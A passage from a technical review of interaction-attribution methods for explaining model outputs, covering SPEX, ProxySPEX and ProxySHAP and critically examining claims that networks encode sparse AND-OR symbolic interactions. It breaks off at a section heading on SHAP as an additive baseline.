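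Every part has a code of b bits that lists its switches. A group's code is the XOR of its members' codes, so a bit is 1 if an odd number of members are connected to that switch. Applying the Fourier formula to these 2ᵇ outputs alone gives one number for each code j:

$$U(j)=\frac{1}{2^b}\sum_{\ell}(-1)^{j\cdot\ell}\,v(S_\ell)=\sum_{T:\ \mathrm{code}(T)=j}F(T).$$

Here S_ℓ is the set of parts present under the switch setting ℓ, and j·ℓ is the number of switches that are on in ℓ and have a 1 in j. Each U(j) is a bin that holds the sum of the coefficients of all groups with code j. With 100 parts and eight switches, each bin sums about 2⁹² coefficients. But if the coefficients are sparse, most bins contain at most one large coefficient, and the rest of the sum is small.

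Suppose a model with seven parts outputs +4 when parts 3 and 5 are both present or both masked, and −4 when only one of them is present. The other parts have no effect, so the only non-zero coefficient is F({3, 5}) = 4. If part 3 is connected to the first of two switches and part 5 to both, then part 3 has code 10, part 5 has code 11, and the pair has code 01.

| Switches on | Present from the pair | Output |
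|---|---|---|
| None | Neither | +4 |
| First | Both | +4 |
| Second | Part 5 | −4 |
| Both | Part 3 | −4 |

The output depends only on the second switch. Bin 01 is therefore (4 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 4, and the other three bins are zero. We have found a coefficient of 4 with four model runs, but we don't yet know which group it belongs to, because 32 of the 128 possible groups have the code 01.

### Reading the members from the signs

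SPEX identifies the group by running the same masks again with some parts reversed, masking those parts where they were present and restoring them where they were masked. A group's coefficient changes sign if the group contains an odd number of the reversed parts and stays the same otherwise.

In the example, reversing part 3 turns the 4 in bin 01 into −4, so part 3 belongs to the group, while part 1 does not because reversing it leaves the bin at 4. Identifying the pair takes seven reversals, for a total of 32 model runs. With 100 parts, it would take 100 reversals, but reversing several parts at once can reduce the number.

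Suppose the analyst makes only three reversals, first of parts 4–7, then of parts 2, 3, 6 and 7, and finally of parts 1, 3, 5 and 7. If the large coefficient belongs to a single part, the three results give that part's number in binary, with 1 for a change of sign and 0 for no change. But if it belongs to the pair of parts 3 and 5, the first two reversals change the sign and the third does not, because it reverses both parts. The result is 110, or 6 in binary, the same as for part 6 alone. Distinguishing groups of several parts takes more reversals.

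Kang and colleagues choose the reversals with a BCH code, an error-correcting code long used in digital communications. Normally a sender transmits a message followed by check bits, and the receiver uses the check bits to repair a few wrong bits. In SPEX, the message is a row of n bits with a 1 for each member of the group. The sign changes supply the check bits, and the message itself is missing. The decoder starts with zeros in its place, so it treats every member of the group as an error to repair. If the code can correct t errors, it finds any group for which

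$$\text{number of members}+\text{number of misread signs}\le t.$$

Kang and colleagues set t to 5. The decoder then finds a pair even with three misread signs, but it is certain to find a group of five only if every sign is right. A sign can be misread when the small coefficients in a bin together outweigh the large one. Values close to zero are most likely to have the wrong sign, so the full version of SPEX also tries changing the least certain signs, which can recover some groups the decoder would otherwise miss.

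### Separating coefficients that share a bin

Two large coefficients in the same bin can make the signs unreadable, so SPEX repeats the procedure three times with new random connections between switches and parts. Groups that share a bin in one round will probably be in separate bins in another.

Suppose part 1 in the example also has a coefficient of 3 and the code 01. Bin 01 then holds 7, and the result of a reversal can be 7, 1, −1 or −7. In another round, part 1 is alone in its bin. SPEX identifies it there and subtracts 3, with the appropriate sign, from its bin in every round. Bin 01 now holds only the 4, which SPEX can decode. Each coefficient SPEX identifies may leave another bin with only one, so it continues until it finds nothing new. This exchange of estimates between bins and coefficients is called message passing.

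Before accepting a group, SPEX checks that the group's code matches the bin and that its predicted signs closely match the measured values. With 256 bins and 100 large coefficients, a given coefficient has about a 68% chance of being alone in its bin in any one round. The chance that it shares a bin in all three rounds is only about 3%, even before any subtraction.

The resulting list of coefficients is a surrogate that predicts the output for any mask. It also gives the other indices directly. For example,

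$$\mathrm{SII}(S)=(-2)^{|S|}\sum_{\substack{R\supseteq S\\ |R|-|S|\ \text{even}}}\frac{F(R)}{|R|-|S|+1}.$$

This sum is short because there are only a few hundred coefficients. In it, a parity term of three parts adds to the scores of each part and of the triple, but not to the scores of its pairs.

### The cost and error of SPEX

The number of model runs is rounds × bins × (reversals + 1). For 100 parts, the code needs 40 reversals, which gives 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs. Butler and colleagues give a figure of roughly 20,000 runs for 100 parts and interactions of order five. The table lists the settings that Kang and colleagues used.

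| Parts | Reversals | Runs with 256 bins | Runs with 16 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–36 | 27 | 21,504 | 1,344 |
| 93–215 | 40 | 31,488 | 1,968 |
| 974–1,992 | 55 | 43,008 | 2,688 |

The compute SPEX needs rises slowly with input length, so it is most useful for long inputs. With 14 parts or fewer, running the model on every mask takes less compute. For somewhat longer inputs, Kang and colleagues suggest listing every parity term up to a chosen order and fitting them with a regression that sets most weights to zero.

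They measured the surrogate's accuracy on 10,000 random masks per input. Among film reviews, average R² was 1.00 for those with 8 to 15 words, 0.87 for those with 64 to 127, and 0.71 for those with more than 1,000. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the average fell from 0.87 with 8 to 15 sentences to 0.63 with 64 to 127. On questions that involve counting or adding up details in a passage, it was between 0.48 and 0.67.

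Because parity functions are orthogonal, these figures also measure the total error in the coefficients. An R² of 0.71 means that the squared errors in the coefficients, including the ones SPEX missed, add up to 29% of the output's variance. That total could come from thousands of tiny errors or a single large one.

The average number of coefficients that SPEX found fell from 370 in the shortest reviews to 82 in the longest, which had more than 1,000 words. A few words and phrases may determine the sentiment of a long review, or SPEX may have lost many weak effects in the noise. The lower R² means that lost effects are at least part of the explanation. Because SPEX searches only for short lists of coefficients, finding a short list is weak evidence of sparsity unless R² is high.

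Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the coefficients are not sparse. They leave a theoretical analysis to future work, so an analyst has to rely on the measured R² rather than a guarantee. The 2014 algorithm they adapted failed on all of their tasks.

### Large interactions with large subsets

SPEX fixes all its masks in advance and treats every small group as equally plausible. Butler and colleagues reduce the computation needed by adding a third assumption, called hierarchy, that if a group has a large coefficient, most of its subsets do too. An algorithm can then find single parts first and build larger groups from them.

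The paper measures hierarchy with the direct subset rate, which is computed on a list of the groups with the k largest coefficients. Removing one part at a time from a group gives a set of smaller groups, and the group's score is the fraction of these that are also on the list. The rate is the average score. In the paper's example, the list contains the empty set, part 1, part 2, and the pair of parts 1 and 3. The empty set scores 1 by convention. Parts 1 and 2 also score 1, because removing either leaves the empty set. The pair scores 1/2, because part 1 is on the list but part 3 is not. The rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 7/8.

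Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task until R² exceeded 0.9. The rate was above 80% for every list length they plotted. They also found that each group could almost always be built up one part at a time without leaving the list. A stricter test, requiring every subset to be on the list, gave somewhat lower rates for longer lists.

This finding is useful for designing a search, but it is weaker evidence of how the models work. Single parts always score 1 when the empty set is on the list, so a list made up mostly of single parts automatically gets a high rate. The rate also depends on the choice of expansion. An AND of three parts has only one Möbius term, the triple, but every subset has an equally large Fourier coefficient, so its Fourier rate is 100%. A model that follows AND rules would therefore be expected to have a high rate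 even if the smaller groups have no effect by themselves.

### Fitting trees to the masked outputs

ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Gradient-boosted trees are small decision trees fitted in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. The fitting procedure builds each tree greedily, adding the split that reduces the error most at each step. It can therefore find a three-part interaction if one part has an effect by itself, a second part adds to it and the third adds more. Butler and colleagues compared boosted trees with a linear model, a random forest and a neural network, and the boosted trees did best on both film reviews and an artificial function with a complete hierarchy.

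The next step converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, working from the leaves upward. Where a tree splits on whether part i is present or masked, the coefficient of a group without i is the average of that group's coefficients in the two branches. The coefficient of the same group with i added is half the difference between those two coefficients (masked minus present).

In the "never fails" example, the tree splits on "never" first and "fails" second. With "never" masked, the leaves are 0 without "fails" and −1 with it, which gives −1/2 for the empty set and +1/2 for "fails". With "never" present, the leaves are −1 without "fails" and +1 with it, which gives 0 for the empty set and −1 for "fails". Combining the branches gives −1/4 for the empty set, −1/4 for each word and +3/4 for the pair. The pair's value is a quarter of the joint term of 3, as expected.

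ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients. It then refits their values to the original outputs if cross-validation shows an improvement. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set on film reviews and captioned images.

On both tasks, ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. Its tests used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for an input of 100 parts. ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX on the small review classifier and five times as fast on the image model. The speedup was smaller than the tenfold reduction in runs because fitting the trees takes longer than decoding bins. This gap should shrink as models get larger and slower.

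In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) apply the same method to training examples and to a network's attention heads. In the largest case, the parts were 50,000 training images, and each of the 300,000 runs required training a new classifier on half of them. That is six runs per image, which, after adjusting for length, is less than a fifth of the smallest number of runs per part that Butler and colleagues used for text.

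### Exact scores from the trees with ProxySHAP

ProxySPEX is designed to find a short list that predicts the output well, but dropping many small coefficients can distort SII and BII scores. Thies and colleagues designed ProxySHAP for analysts who need those scores to be accurate. Like ProxySPEX, it fits boosted trees to masked outputs, but it computes the chosen index exactly and in polynomial time, using leaf formulas like the one for the SII in the previous section instead of Fourier coefficients.

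Computing the scores from the leaves makes deep trees practical. A tree of depth d can have up to 4ᵈ Fourier coefficients, or about a million at depth ten. In tests on nine data sets, using the leaves was from two to more than 10,000 times faster than using Fourier coefficients, except for triples in very shallow trees. A group can have a non-zero SII or BII only if all its members appear on one path from the root to a leaf, so most groups need no calculation.

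The trees are only an approximation of the model, and their exact scores inherit their errors. Since both indices are linear, the error in any score is itself an interaction score:

$$I_S(v)=I_S(\hat v)+I_S(v-\hat v),$$

where v̂ is the function computed by the trees. ProxySHAP can estimate the last term by applying the SHAP-IQ estimator to the differences between the model's outputs and the trees' predictions. If the analyst runs every mask, the corrected scores are exact, however poor the trees are.

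With fewer masks, the correction replaces a systematic error with a random one. Suppose the true score of a pair is 3 and the trees give 2.4, an error of 0.6. The correction helps if its noise is well below 0.6 and does harm if well above. The noise depends on the size of the differences, so good trees make the correction more precise. But the noise still grows quickly with the number of parts and the order of the interaction.

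Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts. For longer inputs, they advise using it only if the number of masks is much larger than n^(k−1), which is 10,000 for triples among 100 parts. On tabular data, the correction improved pair scores for inputs with up to 90 features when there were enough masks, but it made triple scores worse above 30 features, even with the largest number of masks tested.

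### Results on 54 data sets

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with ProxySPEX, KernelSHAP-IQ and the sampling estimators on 54 data sets, usually explaining 30 predictions from each. ProxySHAP generally had the lowest error, often by several orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes did better on pairs when there were about 30 features and many masks.

The comparison between ProxySHAP and ProxySPEX depends partly on ProxySPEX's settings. Both methods used the same untuned trees, although ProxySPEX normally tunes its own. ProxySPEX also kept only enough coefficients to account for 95% of their total squared size. When Thies and colleagues raised this threshold, ProxySPEX's scores moved closer to ProxySHAP's. This shows that discarding small coefficients makes SII estimates worse, but not that ProxySPEX is worse at finding the few largest interactions.

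The data sets also provide little evidence about long texts. Forty-six of the 54 are tables, and the only language task has 14 tokens. For every table with more than 25 features, including the three with more than 1,000, the model was a set of boosted trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour a tree-based method, but point out that ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other models, such as image and graph networks.

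Their test closest to a long prompt used the image-and-caption model CLIP, with about 60 to 72 image patches and words. They had no exact scores to compare with, so they used each explanation to rank the patches and words, then measured how the output changed as they added or removed them in that order. ProxySHAP without the correction gave better results for its computing time than ProxySPEX or the regression designed for this task. The correction made ProxySHAP about ten times slower and did not improve its results.

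### Where the assumptions fail

A pure parity of many parts is sparse but has no hierarchy. Suppose five sentences in a prompt each state that someone flips a light switch, and the prompt then asks whether the light is on. If a model answers correctly for every subset of the sentences, masking any one of them reverses the answer. The value function then has one large coefficient, for the group of all five sentences, and a coefficient of zero for every smaller group.

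The average output here is the same whether a given sentence is present or masked, so a greedy tree's first question can't reduce the error. Neither can its second, third or fourth. The fifth would help only if the tree had already chosen the other four sentences by chance.

Butler and colleagues tested this weakness with an artificial function made of ten parity terms, each over five randomly chosen parts, with no terms over fewer parts. As expected, boosted trees performed poorly. SPEX is much better suited to such a function because ten coefficients rarely share a bin and there are no small ones to corrupt the signs. ProxySHAP's correction helps little on a long input, because the trees explain almost none of the output and the differences between their predictions and the output are as large as the output itself.

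An analyst can detect this failure by testing the trees on new masks, where their R² will be close to zero. If the prompt also contains ordinary effects that the trees capture well, the missing parity term lowers R² only by its share of the variance. A low R² doesn't identify which parts are involved, so the next step would be to run SPEX.

An AND of many parts is harder to detect. If a conclusion needs ten facts, its value function is neither sparse nor of low order in the Fourier expansion. Only one mask in 1,024 keeps all ten facts, so 3,000 random masks would include about three examples. Because the interaction changes the output on so few masks, missing it would also barely affect R² if the prompt has other effects of similar size. Yet on the full prompt, the answer depends on every one of the ten facts. Ten extra runs, each removing one fact from the full prompt, would reveal this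 dependence.

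## Whether networks can be described by a few AND and OR interactions

SPEX and ProxySPEX assume that only a few interactions matter because this makes long inputs feasible to analyze. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes the stronger claim that trained networks use a small number of symbolic patterns, each an AND or an OR of some parts of the input. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) reported that such patterns emerge in sufficiently trained networks, and *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) reported about 20 to 80 per input.

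### Splitting the output into an AND part and an OR part

The method runs the model on all 2ⁿ masked inputs and writes each output as a sum of two parts,

$$v_{\mathrm{and}}(T)=\tfrac12 v(T)+\gamma_T,\qquad v_{\mathrm{or}}(T)=\tfrac12 v(T)-\gamma_T,$$

where each γ is a free number. It then computes a weight for every group S from each part:

$$I_{\mathrm{and}}(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}v_{\mathrm{and}}(T),\qquad I_{\mathrm{or}}(S)=-\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}v_{\mathrm{or}}(N\setminus T).$$

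The AND weights are the Möbius coefficients of the AND part. The OR weights come from the same calculation with kept and masked parts swapped. An OR term adds its weight to the output when at least one of its members is present. An optimiser chooses the γ values that minimise the total strength, which is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. This pushes many weights to zero. The analyst then drops every term below a threshold and calls the rest salient.

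Suppose a model is given a weather report in which an analyst can mask the words "heavy", "rain" and "storm". The model's score for "flooding" as the next word is v.

| Words kept | Output | AND part | OR part |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, or "heavy" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "rain" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "storm" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "heavy", "rain" | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| "heavy", "storm" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "rain", "storm" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
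| all three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The ordinary Möbius expansion of this output has four terms: 1 for "rain", 1 for "storm", −1 for "rain" and "storm" together, and 2 for "heavy" and "rain" together. Their total strength is 5. Setting every γ to zero gives eight terms with a total strength of 6. The split in the table gives only two terms, with a total strength of 3. The AND weight of "heavy" and "rain" is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2, and the OR weight of "rain" and "storm" is −(1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = 1. No split can have a lower total strength, because the weights always sum to v(N) − v(∅), which is 3.

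This best split is unique, but some games have more than one. In game B from the first section, two sentences each add 0.5 to the output independently. One solution gives each sentence a weight of 0.5. Another gives the pair an AND weight of 0.5 and an OR weight of 0.5, which also produces 0.5 with one sentence and 1 with both. Both solutions have two terms and a total strength of 1, so the method could report two interactions in a model that only adds the sentences' separate effects.

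### The argument for symbolic patterns

The group argues that the terms reproduce the model's output on every masked input, that only a few terms are salient, and that the salient terms recur across inputs and models. On this basis, *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) treats each salient interaction as a "primitive" of the network and the rest as negligible noise.

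AND and OR terms, like the Möbius expansion, can reproduce the outputs of any function, so reproducing a network's outputs is not evidence about networks. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof for language models, but the proof uses no property of a language model. For an input with ten parts, there are 2,046 weights to match 1,023 outputs (not counting the fully masked input), so infinitely many sets of weights fit exactly.

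Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, make a similar point against older methods, writing that a good match between a network and a surrogate does not guarantee that the two use the same inference patterns. They consider their own explanations faithful because, besides matching the network, these are sparse and transferable, and each interaction consistently favours the same category.

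### The conditions in the sparsity theorem

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved a limit on the number of salient AND terms. Let ū(m) be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all sets S of m parts. The theorem assumes that:

1. no interaction involves more than M parts;
2. ū(m) never falls as m rises, so that on average the model becomes more confident as it sees more of the input;
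3. confidence doesn't collapse under masking: for some constant p, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)ᵖ ū(m) whenever m′ is smaller than m.

The proof works with the sum Aₖ of all Möbius coefficients of order k. A random set of m parts contains a given group of k parts with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), so

$$\bar u(m)=\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{\binom{m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}A_k.$$

Limits on the averages therefore limit the sums Aₖ. If ηₖ is the fraction of the total strength at order k that remains after positive and negative terms cancel, then at most |Aₖ|/(τηₖ) terms of that order have magnitude τ or more.

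None of the three conditions restricts ηₖ, and calculating it requires knowing the interactions, so the theorem cannot show in advance that a network is sparse. A thousand large positive terms and a thousand large negative ones could nearly cancel, leaving a small sum. Ren, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes much weaker when cancellation is nearly complete.

The conditions were checked on three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, using ten words from each of 1,000 sentences. For 85% to 90% of the sentences, average confidence rose steadily with the number of words, and p was around 0.9 to 1.5. These sentences had on average 29 to 51 salient interactions out of 1,024, far fewer than the theoretical bound, which averaged between 184 and 293. The remaining sentences violated the second condition but still had fairly few salient interactions, between 43 and 80.

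These models often meet the conditions, at least for ten words, but sparsity does not require them. If a conclusion needs all ten facts in a prompt, confidence falls to zero when any fact is missing. This violates the third condition, yet the value function is a single AND term. Parity, by contrast, produces many terms, but Ren, Gao and colleagues exclude it as untypical of classification. That reason is less convincing for language models, which also answer questions that require counting or tracking changes.

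How fast the bound grows with the number of input parts, n, is also unsettled. The group's papers report empirical exponents of n ranging from 0.9–1.2 to 1.9–2.2. For 100 parts, raising n to these exponents gives 63 to 251 for the lower range and about 6,300 to 25,000 for the upper range, before dividing by the threshold.

### How few terms are enough

*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, August 2026) presents the group's broadest evidence, from tests on image classifiers, a classifier of three-dimensional shapes and language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The tests used nine or ten parts per input. The average number of salient AND and OR terms ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models, out of about 2,000 possible for ten parts, and did not depend much on model size. The 100 strongest terms predicted the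 outputs on all masked inputs with an R² of about 0.997.

They also replaced the theorem's three conditions with two: average confidence must rise as more parts are kept, and it must rise smoothly. The bound still depends on cancellation, so they measured it. In language models, an average of 38% of the strength remained after cancellation within each order, and more than 10% remained for nearly 97% of inputs.

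The fitting method is designed to minimise total strength, which could itself explain why it finds few strong terms. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) describes the fitted split as a way to increase sparsity without reducing faithfulness. Zhang, Ren and Lou argue that the optimiser's preference does not guarantee a sparse result, so they count the terms. The earlier sparsity study supports them, because it found only a few dozen salient interactions using ordinary Möbius coefficients, with no fitted split.

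But a model can have few terms without having symbolic patterns. One that only added up the effects of ten words would have ten terms and no interactions. The counts also depend on the threshold, which is 5% of the largest interaction in the sparsity study and 2% of the average change in output in the August overview.

### Transfer between inputs and between models

To test whether interactions recur across inputs, Zhang, Ren and Lou divided 50 photographs of people with glasses into nine facial parts and 100 motorbike shapes into nine mechanical parts. For each category, they listed the 100 most common salient interactions. The lists covered an average of 83.0% of the salient interactions in each photograph and 68.7% of those in each motorbike shape.

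These figures need a comparison, because high coverage could mean only that most salient terms involve one or two parts. Nine parts have only nine single effects and 36 pairs, so a list of 100 has room for every single effect and for every pair as both an AND and an OR. Ren, Gao and colleagues argue that transfer follows from sparsity anyway, since a network that used different interactions on every input would need an enormous number of them in total. This makes transfer plausible, but a network could have an enormous total and still use only a few interactions on each input.

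For language models, the main evidence comes from comparing models on the same prompt. Lou and colleagues took 20 sentences each from financial texts and Wikipedia articles, and chose ten words in each sentence. They explained a next word to which both models in a pair assigned a high probability. An interaction counted as shared if it was salient and had the same sign in both models. On average, the models shared 2 to 22 interactions, while 58 to 78 were not shared.

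If two models each had 80 salient terms chosen at random from 2,046, they would share about three, and half of those would agree in sign. Finding 22 shared terms is therefore far above chance, while finding two is not. The shared terms were stronger than the others, involved fewer words and mostly raised the predicted word's score.

Lou and colleagues emphasise that, among more advanced models, shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the prediction, even across model families. This measure compares the net effects of the shared and unshared interactions. If the shared terms are all positive and sum to +2, and the others are +5 and −4, the measure attributes 2/3 of the prediction to the shared terms, although the others make up 82% of the total strength.

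They interpret the cancellation as a sign that the non-shared terms are mostly noise. But terms that cancel on the full input may not cancel when some words are masked. In the ordinary Möbius expansion of the weather example, the +1 for "storm" and the −1 for the pair "rain" and "storm" cancel when all three words are present. Together they describe a real feature of the model, that "storm" matters only without "rain". Also, if the non-shared terms are noise, at least 70% of the salient interactions in these language models are not the "primitives" described in the symbolic claim.

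### Prompt changes, fine-tuning and overfitting

If salient interactions are the patterns a model uses, they should survive a change in the formatting of a prompt. Qin and colleagues found that most do not. They summarised the instability of 50 open language models with a score that averages, over all salient interactions,

$$\frac{|I-I'|}{\tfrac12\left(|I|+|I'|\right)},$$

where I and I′ are an interaction's strengths under two templates. The score is 0 for no change and 2 for a reversal of sign. It ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. A score of 1.27 is what a model would get if every salient interaction kept its sign but changed by a factor of about 4.5.

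The ranking of models barely changed across 16 thresholds. Instability scores were lower for larger models, for models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and for prompts with worked examples, mainly because interactions among few words became more stable. Qin and colleagues treat the instability as a hidden weakness of the models, but ties between splits, like the one in game B, could cause part of it.

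*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* tracked interactions in Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 8 billion parameters during supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of good answers. Within roughly the first 1,000 steps, fine-tuning removed many high-order interactions that largely cancelled one another and almost never appeared in a second model. Later training added new interactions of the same kind, while the gap between training and test loss grew. In most cases, more than half of the interactions that survived throughout, weighted by strength, also appeared in the second model.

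The paper concludes that the surviving interactions are the backbone of the model's predictions. This partly follows from how they were selected, because an interaction survives only if it stays above the threshold, and a strong interaction is also more likely to pass the threshold in another model. The paper also reports that the surviving interactions alone predict the correct word better than the removed ones. But it calculates each prediction by adding up the interactions in the group, so a group whose interactions cancel out will give the correct word a probability near 50%.

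The evidence on overfitting is more direct. Zhang, Ren and Lou trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of a data set. More than 70% of the strength of single-part effects appeared in both copies, compared with about 33% for six-part interactions. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* that as a network overfits, complex, mutually cancelling interactions appear on only some training examples. Networks with different parameters in their early layers developed these interactions on quite different examples, even when their overall performance was similar. Many high-order interactions therefore seem to depend on chance differences in training, although the larger errors in high-order coefficients could also contribute to the mismatch.

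### Chosen parts and removed noise

Nearly all these studies explain about ten parts and leave the rest of the input in place. For language models, Zhang, Ren and Lou picked meaningful phrases by hand. Lou and colleagues chose words at random after removing articles, prepositions and conjunctions, which include "if" and "unless". For most images, the parts were the ten blocks with the highest average activation in an early layer.

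Fixing the other words can hide interactions. In the "never fails" example, if "never" is always present, "fails" has a single effect of +2 and no interaction appears. So even when a short list of terms describes the effects of ten words, those words may still have many interactions with the rest of the prompt.

The authors make this restriction to limit computation, since ten parts already take 1,024 model runs per prompt. They point to SPEX and ProxySPEX as ways to handle more parts, but those methods find short lists of Fourier terms, not AND and OR terms.

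The extraction also removes presumed noise. Lou and colleagues let the optimiser adjust each output by up to 1% of the difference between the outputs for the full and the fully masked input. These adjustments hardly affect the match with the outputs, but they can greatly change high-order terms. A Möbius coefficient of order seven combines 128 outputs, so it could change by up to 1.28 times that difference. Ren, Gao and colleagues justify the removal by the same arithmetic, because tiny random fluctuations would otherwise produce large false interactions. The adjustment is reasonable if the goal is a compact approximation, but it weakens the finding that networks have few high-order interactions, because the optimiser can also use it to remove real ones.

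### Untrained networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that many explanation methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It compares this to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found "activity" linked to the emotions in the pictures. The paper recommends also applying the explanation method to randomised networks and reporting only what exceeds that baseline.

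Ren, Zhang and colleagues computed interactions for image, text and shape classifiers before, during and after training. Before training, most of the interaction strength was at medium orders. Training first removed these interactions and strengthened the low-order ones, then added higher-order interactions again as the networks began to overfit.

*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the initial pattern as pure noise. If all interactions are random and equally large on average, the strength at each order is proportional to the number of groups of that size. Ten parts form 10 groups of size one, 252 of size five and 1 of size ten. Adding random noise to a trained network's parameters produced new interactions with a similar distribution. The method therefore doesn't find the low-order pattern of trained networks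 everywhere, which is the best evidence that the pattern reflects learning. Cheng and colleagues caution that their analysis describes only the overall distribution and cannot show whether a particular interaction generalises.

A fuller control would apply the same split and threshold to untrained networks, then compare the number of salient terms, the R² of the top 100 and the overlap between two networks. Twenty untrained networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05. For one prompt with ten parts, this would take 20,480 model runs.

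The dead-salmon paper also stresses that several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, and random networks would not help with this problem. The paper recommends reporting all of the explanations instead of an arbitrary one, which for game B would mean reporting both the two single effects and the AND–OR pair. Zhang, Ren and Lou accept that AND and OR terms are only one possible representation and are "not fully equivalent" to the function the network computes. They call the terms an "analytical lens", which is a more modest claim than saying the network itself uses symbolic patterns.

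## Whether interaction scores predict the model better than additive scores

A function with interaction terms includes the additive function as a special case, so it can always match the outputs used for fitting at least as closely as the additive function can. A useful comparison therefore tests both on masked inputs left out of the fit. In most published experiments, interactions improve these predictions, but the gain depends on the additive method used for comparison, the number of masks and the interaction index.

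### The two tests

Let v̂ be the surrogate's prediction of the model's output v. The first test measures R² on fresh random masks:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\bigl(\hat v(S)-v(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S\bigl(v(S)-\bar v\bigr)^2},$$

where v̄ is the model's average output. Perfect predictions score 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

For the removal test, the analyst uses the surrogate to find the r parts whose removal should change the output most, then removes them and runs the model:

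$$\mathrm{Rem}(r)=\frac{|v(N)-v(S^*)|}{|v(N)|},\qquad S^*=\underset{|S|=n-r}{\arg\max}\,|\hat v(N)-\hat v(S)|.$$

With an additive surrogate, the analyst only has to sort the coefficients to choose which parts to remove. When the surrogate includes interactions, the best pair to remove may not include the best single part, so Butler and colleagues rewrite the surrogate as AND terms and solve an integer program. Dividing by v(N) makes the score depend on where the output scale has its zero, but this does not affect which method does better on a given input. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two similar tests for language models, which involve removing the top-ranked parts and predicting the relative effects of different removals.

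A surrogate can do fairly well on the first test and fail the second. Suppose sentences a and b state the same fact, which adds 1 to the output if either or both are present, and an unrelated sentence c adds 0.4. The best additive fit gives a and b 0.5 each and c 0.4, with an R² of 0.73. For r = 1, it selects a or b, but removing either one doesn't change the output because the other remains. A surrogate that includes the interaction of −1 between a and b selects c, and removing c lowers the output from 1.4 to 1.

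### How much an additive function misses

Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with other methods on 160 film reviews (the Sentiment data), 100 HotpotQA questions and 100 questions from DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic. The small classifier DistilBERT scored the reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the questions. SPEX used between 16,128 and 43,008 masks per input. The table shows average R² on 10,000 fresh masks. The additive column shows results for a linear regression on random masks, which estimates Banzhaf values. LIME's R² was within 0.01 of the regression's in every row.

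| Input | Additive | All pairs added | SPEX | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| Sentiment, over 1,000 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 | −0.31 |
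| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.44 | – | 0.48 | −5.29 |

The additive column also shows how far these models are from being additive. The best possible additive R² is the share of the variance due to single parts, and a regression with this many masks should come close to it. The rest of the variance is due to interactions, and it is roughly 16% in the shortest reviews, 41% in the longest, and about half or more in both question sets.

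On short inputs, SPEX explains much of what an additive function misses, but it explains little of it on long inputs, which Kang and colleagues designed it for. On the shortest HotpotQA inputs, it explains 0.49 of the 0.62 that an additive function misses. On HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 127 sentences, it explains 0.10 of 0.47, and on DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, it explains only 0.04 of 0.56.

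Pairs alone often provide most of the gain over additive scores. On reviews of 32 to 63 words, adding every pair raises R² by 0.22, compared with 0.25 for SPEX, and on HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 sentences, pairs do slightly better than SPEX. On the shortest HotpotQA inputs, however, pairs provide only about half of the gain.

In the removal test, SPEX did about as well as pair-based methods on reviews of 32 to 63 words and better than every other method on DROP and HotpotQA inputs of that length. On longer inputs, where the other interaction methods were too slow to run, it beat the single-part methods.

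### Why SHAP is the wrong additive rival

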